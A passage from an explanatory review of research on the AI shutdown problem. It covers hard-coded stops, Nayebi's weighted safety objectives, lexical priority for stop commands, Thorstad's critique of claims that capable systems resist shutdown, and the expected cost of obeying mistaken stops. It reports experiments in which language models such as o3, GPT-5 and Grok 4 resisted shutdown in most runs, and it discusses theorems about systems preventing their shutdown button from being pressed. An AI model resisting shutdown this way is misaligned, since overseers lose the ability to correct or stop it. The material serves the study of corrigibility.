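Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility, and that a designer who knew this utility could simply build a system to maximise it. Designers would instead have to approximate the two conditions, for example by having the system explain the consequences of its plans and by penalising large or irreversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on the person's utility, but someone has to define shutdown, and switching off a system that has handed its work to other systems may achieve nothing. For the cup robot, obedience is much easier to engineer than vigilance, since a person on the phone may not see the cup coming.

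### Ranking the stop above the task

Nayebi gives the machine five separate objectives. In order of priority, they are waiting for the person's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The machine adds them up with weights α₁ to α₅, which decrease and must satisfy several conditions. One of these is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

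where B is the largest size the task reward can have. Acting without approval then loses the machine more than it could gain from lying, side effects and the task combined. The task reward may omit features or even have the wrong sign, and the machine will still wait. But B has to cover mistaken rewards as well as true ones. In Carey's game, it would have to be at least 54, the value that the faulty robot expects, and not just 50.

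Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the machine learns its objectives imperfectly. In a single round, the bound is proportional to the planning error plus four times the error in the objectives, and wider gaps between the weights lower the bound. The error in the objectives is the largest error over all possible histories, so accuracy on average doesn't guarantee a low bound.

The guarantee for many rounds is far more restrictive. In the first version of the paper, it requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total reward possible in one round, where γ is the discount rate. The margin for avoiding side effects is at most α₄, which is less than a quarter of that total, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9. This excludes any machine that gives much weight to what happens after the next step.

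A machine that accepts every correction can still leave the person worse off if she approves bad plans. Like Carey and Everitt, Nayebi has to assume that the person is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless to guarantee a benefit. Nayebi also proves that if someone tampers with the machine, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever break the rules, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

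*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows why a fixed bonus for obeying a stop may be too small. Suppose the bonus is 10 and each unfinished task is worth 4. The system obeys if two tasks remain but ignores the stop if three do. An infinite bonus would make it obey, but it could no longer compare tasks, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2. The paper proposes that the system compare options first by whether they comply with the stop, and by task value only when they tie, so that no amount of task value can outweigh a stop.

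Designers have to build in the priority of stop commands over the preference model. If a system learns from data on people's choices that doesn't record whether a stop command was in force, it will learn only whether people more often preferred it on or off.

The paper argues for allowing incomplete preferences because the task itself can produce apparent errors. A person who has to choose between options she can't compare may answer differently on different occasions. A robot will treat this inconsistency as error, and if it has no uncertainty about her utility, it will never defer to her. Letting her say that she can't compare the options removes the apparent errors.

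Strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot whose first rule is never to kill can't drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of killing someone. The paper describes shutdown as an easier case because the instruction is clear and others can prepare for the consequences of shutdown, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

*Corrigibility Transformation* presents a way to modify any goal so that it meets most of Soares and colleagues' conditions for shutdown, and extends the method to successors. The original goal must still ensure that people are informed enough to request a shutdown and that the shutdown does no harm. If that goal omits a relevant feature, the AI could fail to meet either requirement.

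| Proposal | What may be wrong | What must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Carey: hard-coded stop | Reward function and prior | The stop code, and the absence of routes around it |
| Carey and Everitt: conditions for control | The task objective | The person's vigilance, the harmlessness of stopping, the definition of shutdown |
| Nayebi: ranked objectives | The task reward, within its bound | The measures of the four safety objectives, and the gaps between weights |
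| *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*: strict priority | The learned task utility | The reading of the stop instruction, and a safe fallback |

### A dispute over how hard the problem is

Much of this work assumes that capable systems will often resist commands to stop. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that no one has shown this for the case that matters in arguments about existential risk, where people ask a system to stop when it is about to cause an existential catastrophe. Staying switched on helps with many goals, but a system may have several goals at once, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them.

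Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which holds that, under six assumptions, a system that prefers what would happen if its shutdown button stayed unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes the system's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat what it has found, yet prefer to drop it once its owner says so. A request to shut down can likewise change the system's preferences, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic and because a system that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to defying them.

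This reply assumes that the system draws the right conclusion from the request. Carey's faulty robot doesn't, because its sign error makes the harmful action look best whatever the person's order reveals. Thorstad's case is stronger for catastrophes, since a system can understand an emphatic warning without a perfect model of human preferences. For example, a robot may give weight to a person's survival even if it fails to model how close a cup comes to her.

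Experiments on language models are inconclusive. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which models solving maths problems learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by also explaining how to comply.

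This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. However, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports that most models in the study resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over user messages. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that AI systems usually treat their goals as settled, in which case uncertainty gives them no reason to defer. It also acknowledges the rival view that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility stable.

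Thorstad adds that some solutions sacrifice too much performance. One method trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes a reason to resist being stopped. In a small grid world, an agent can press a button to gain three extra moves and collect more coins. An agent trained with this method chooses at random between the shorter and longer runs, however many coins the extra moves would bring.

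### The cost of obeying mistaken stops

A hard-coded stop affects performance only when someone uses it, but the system then obeys mistaken stops too. Suppose a stop is justified with probability j. If it is, it prevents a loss of L, and if it isn't, it forgoes a gain of G. Obeying is better on average when

jL > (1 − j)G

With L = 50 and G = 2, as in Carey's game, the system should obey if more than about 4% of stops are justified. If the person wrongly stopped one in ten of the risky actions that were good for her, she would lose 0.1 on average. The stop command would still be worth having if the chance of a sign error was above 0.4%.

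The case for deferring is less clear when the possible harm is modest. In the earlier Gaussian example, letting a noisy person veto the action lost 0.23 if the robot's belief was accurate and gained 0.21 if its model omitted a feature. A designer choosing one rule for both situations should give her the veto only if the chance of an omission exceeded about 52%. The robot can't make this judgement itself, because its estimate of j would come from the model in doubt. The designer can make it in advance for each kind of task, using records of past stops.

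Mistaken stops matter less if people can undo them. Someone who stops a cup robot by accident can restart it and lose only a few seconds. But stopping can be dangerous, as it would be for a system in charge of an electricity network. Carey and Everitt say that a system should ideally shut down by ending its influence on the world and responsibly returning control to the user. A self-driving car might pull over, and the cup robot might hold the cup level until someone takes it. Designing such a fallback requires some knowledge of what people care about, since a robot that freezes while holding hot coffee over a laptop has obeyed the command but not made the situation safe.

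Designers must also decide whose stop commands a system should obey, such as whether a self-driving car should stop for a toddler. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit users' control to block unreasonable or harmful requests. A car can enforce such a limit by checking who gave the command, without estimating what that person wants.
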